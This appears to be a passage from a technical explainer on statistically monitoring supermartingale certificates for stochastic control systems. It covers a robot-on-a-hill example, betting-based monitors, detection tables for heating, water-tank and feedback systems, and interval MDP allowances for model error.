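The robot from the first section starts at distance 10 and moves 0.01 per step, slipping back a quarter of the time. Its certificate is V(x) = x with ε = 0.005, and the robot has arrived once its distance is at most 1. A hill that the model doesn't include now lies between distances 7 and 3. It raises the probability of a slip by up to a, with the maximum at distance 5.

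With B = 0.02, the score is −1/4 for a step forward and 3/4 for a slip. On level ground the expected score is 3/4 × (−1/4) + 1/4 × 3/4 = 0, so the bet is fair. At the steepest point the expected score is *a*.

Suppose a = 0.25 and the monitor always stakes 1/2. A step forward multiplies its wealth by 0.875, and a slip multiplies it by 1.375. At the steepest point, a step forward and a slip are equally likely, and one of each multiplies the wealth by about 1.2. If the robot stayed there, a wealth of 1 would typically grow to 20 in about 33 steps.

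With the same stake on level ground, three steps forward and one slip multiply the wealth by 0.92. The robot needs about 600 steps to reach the hill, and by then the wealth would typically have shrunk to a few millionths. The monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues therefore sets its stakes according to past scores and bets nothing if their weighted sum is zero or negative. It also reserves part of its initial wealth to open new accounts at regular intervals.

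The weights can be equal, or they can favour recent scores or scores from nearby states. Most versions of the monitor needed a median of 440 to 670 observations on the hill to raise an alarm. Crossing the hill takes about 800 steps even without extra slips, so the robot was often already far across when the alarm came.

An alarm doesn't always mean that the robot will fail. For a = 0.0625, the robot still gets closer by at least 0.00375 per step on average. V is then a ranking supermartingale with a smaller ε, so the robot arrives with probability 1. Only the bound on its mean arrival time rises, from 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps to about 2,667.

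### How quickly the monitor detected violations

The clearest tests use three control systems for which Giacobbe and colleagues could calculate exactly when the condition was violated. One heats a building, one regulates two water tanks, and the third is a linear system with a standard feedback controller. Each setting had 50 runs of up to 32,768 observations. The table shows how many runs led to an alarm. Where at least half did, it also gives the median delay in brackets, measured in observations.

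| Change | Share of observations with a violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Bursts of inflow, probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bursts of inflow, probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

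In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some regions but holds on average over the run. Equal weights hide this violation, but weighting by nearby states can reveal it. Across all 18 changed settings of the three systems, weighting by nearby states raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for equal weights.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 neural policies and certificates from the experiments of Badings and colleagues. When the monitor checked only whether V rises on average, it raised an alarm in 43% of the disturbed runs with the scheme that weights by nearby states, and in about 11% with the other two schemes. To get longer runs, they had slowed the systems' motion by a factor of 20 and made other adjustments. Nobody had verified the certificates for the adjusted systems, even without a disturbance, so these figures are not detection rates.

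### What silence does not prove

The absence of an alarm does not confirm the certificate. In the tanks with a burst probability of 0.35, the condition failed at about one observation in 18, but the monitor raised no alarm in any of the 50 runs.

The theory shows how slow detection can be. Suppose the expected score is at least μ at every step, no score exceeds 1, and the monitor always stakes μ/2. With its full initial wealth and δ = 0.05, it is then guaranteed to raise an alarm with probability at least 95% within

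8·ln(400)/μ² ≈ 48/μ²

observations. This is about 4,800 for μ = 0.1 and 480,000 for μ = 0.01. In the tanks, the expected score during violations was about 0.006, for which the formula gives more than a million observations even if the violation never stops. The formula is only an upper limit, and the monitor may be faster in practice.

A run also tests the condition only at the states it visits. A RASM has to decrease near the unsafe set too, but a good policy rarely goes there, so a change there may go unnoticed until the first dangerous run. Many reach-avoid tasks are also short, so the system may have reached the target or crashed before there is enough evidence.

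The monitor also requires the true state and a valid B. For a nonnegative V, B = V(x) is always valid because V can't fall by more than its current value. But V(x) is 5 at the steepest point of the hill, 250 times the value of B used above, which makes every score 250 times smaller. B = 0.02 relies on the robot never moving forward by more than 0.025 in one step, which is another assumption about the real system.

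### Absorbing the error in advance

An interval MDP can allow for some error before anything goes wrong. If the user is unsure of a transition probability, a wider interval covers all the plausible values, and the worst-case calculation stays the same. For the six-state system, the guarantee from state 1 depends as follows on the highest upward probability that the intervals allow:

| Highest upward probability allowed | Guaranteed reach-avoid probability |
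|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.968 |
| 0.34 | 0.965 |
| 0.36 | 0.954 |
| 0.40 | 0.924 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 |

Allowing for a probability of 0.36 instead of 1/3 lowers the guarantee by little more than one percentage point, and the bound holds even if that probability changes at every step. On a continuous state space, the reduction can be much larger because the intervals are already wide, and the guarantee without a deadline can drop to 0.

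A certificate can include the same allowance if V has to decrease for every probability in the interval. In the six-state system, a function based on powers of 16/9 instead of 2 works for all upward probabilities up to 0.36 and proves bounds arbitrarily close to 0.954. The advantage of the finite model is that the user can widen the intervals and repeat the calculation without searching for a new function.

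Both methods cover only errors that were anticipated. *VeRecycle* raises this objection to interval and parametric MDPs, which require either listing the possible changes in advance or recalculating afterwards. If the real upward probability is 0.45 and the intervals extend only to 0.36, the bound of 0.954 is no longer guaranteed, and the error can't be detected from the finite model alone.

A monitor could give that warning for a finite model too. Let P_low(x) be the interval model's lower bound for the region that contains x. As long as the real probabilities lie within the intervals, 1 − P_low(x) never rises in expectation before the run ends, so the monitor could use the same bets. Giacobbe and colleagues did not test this.
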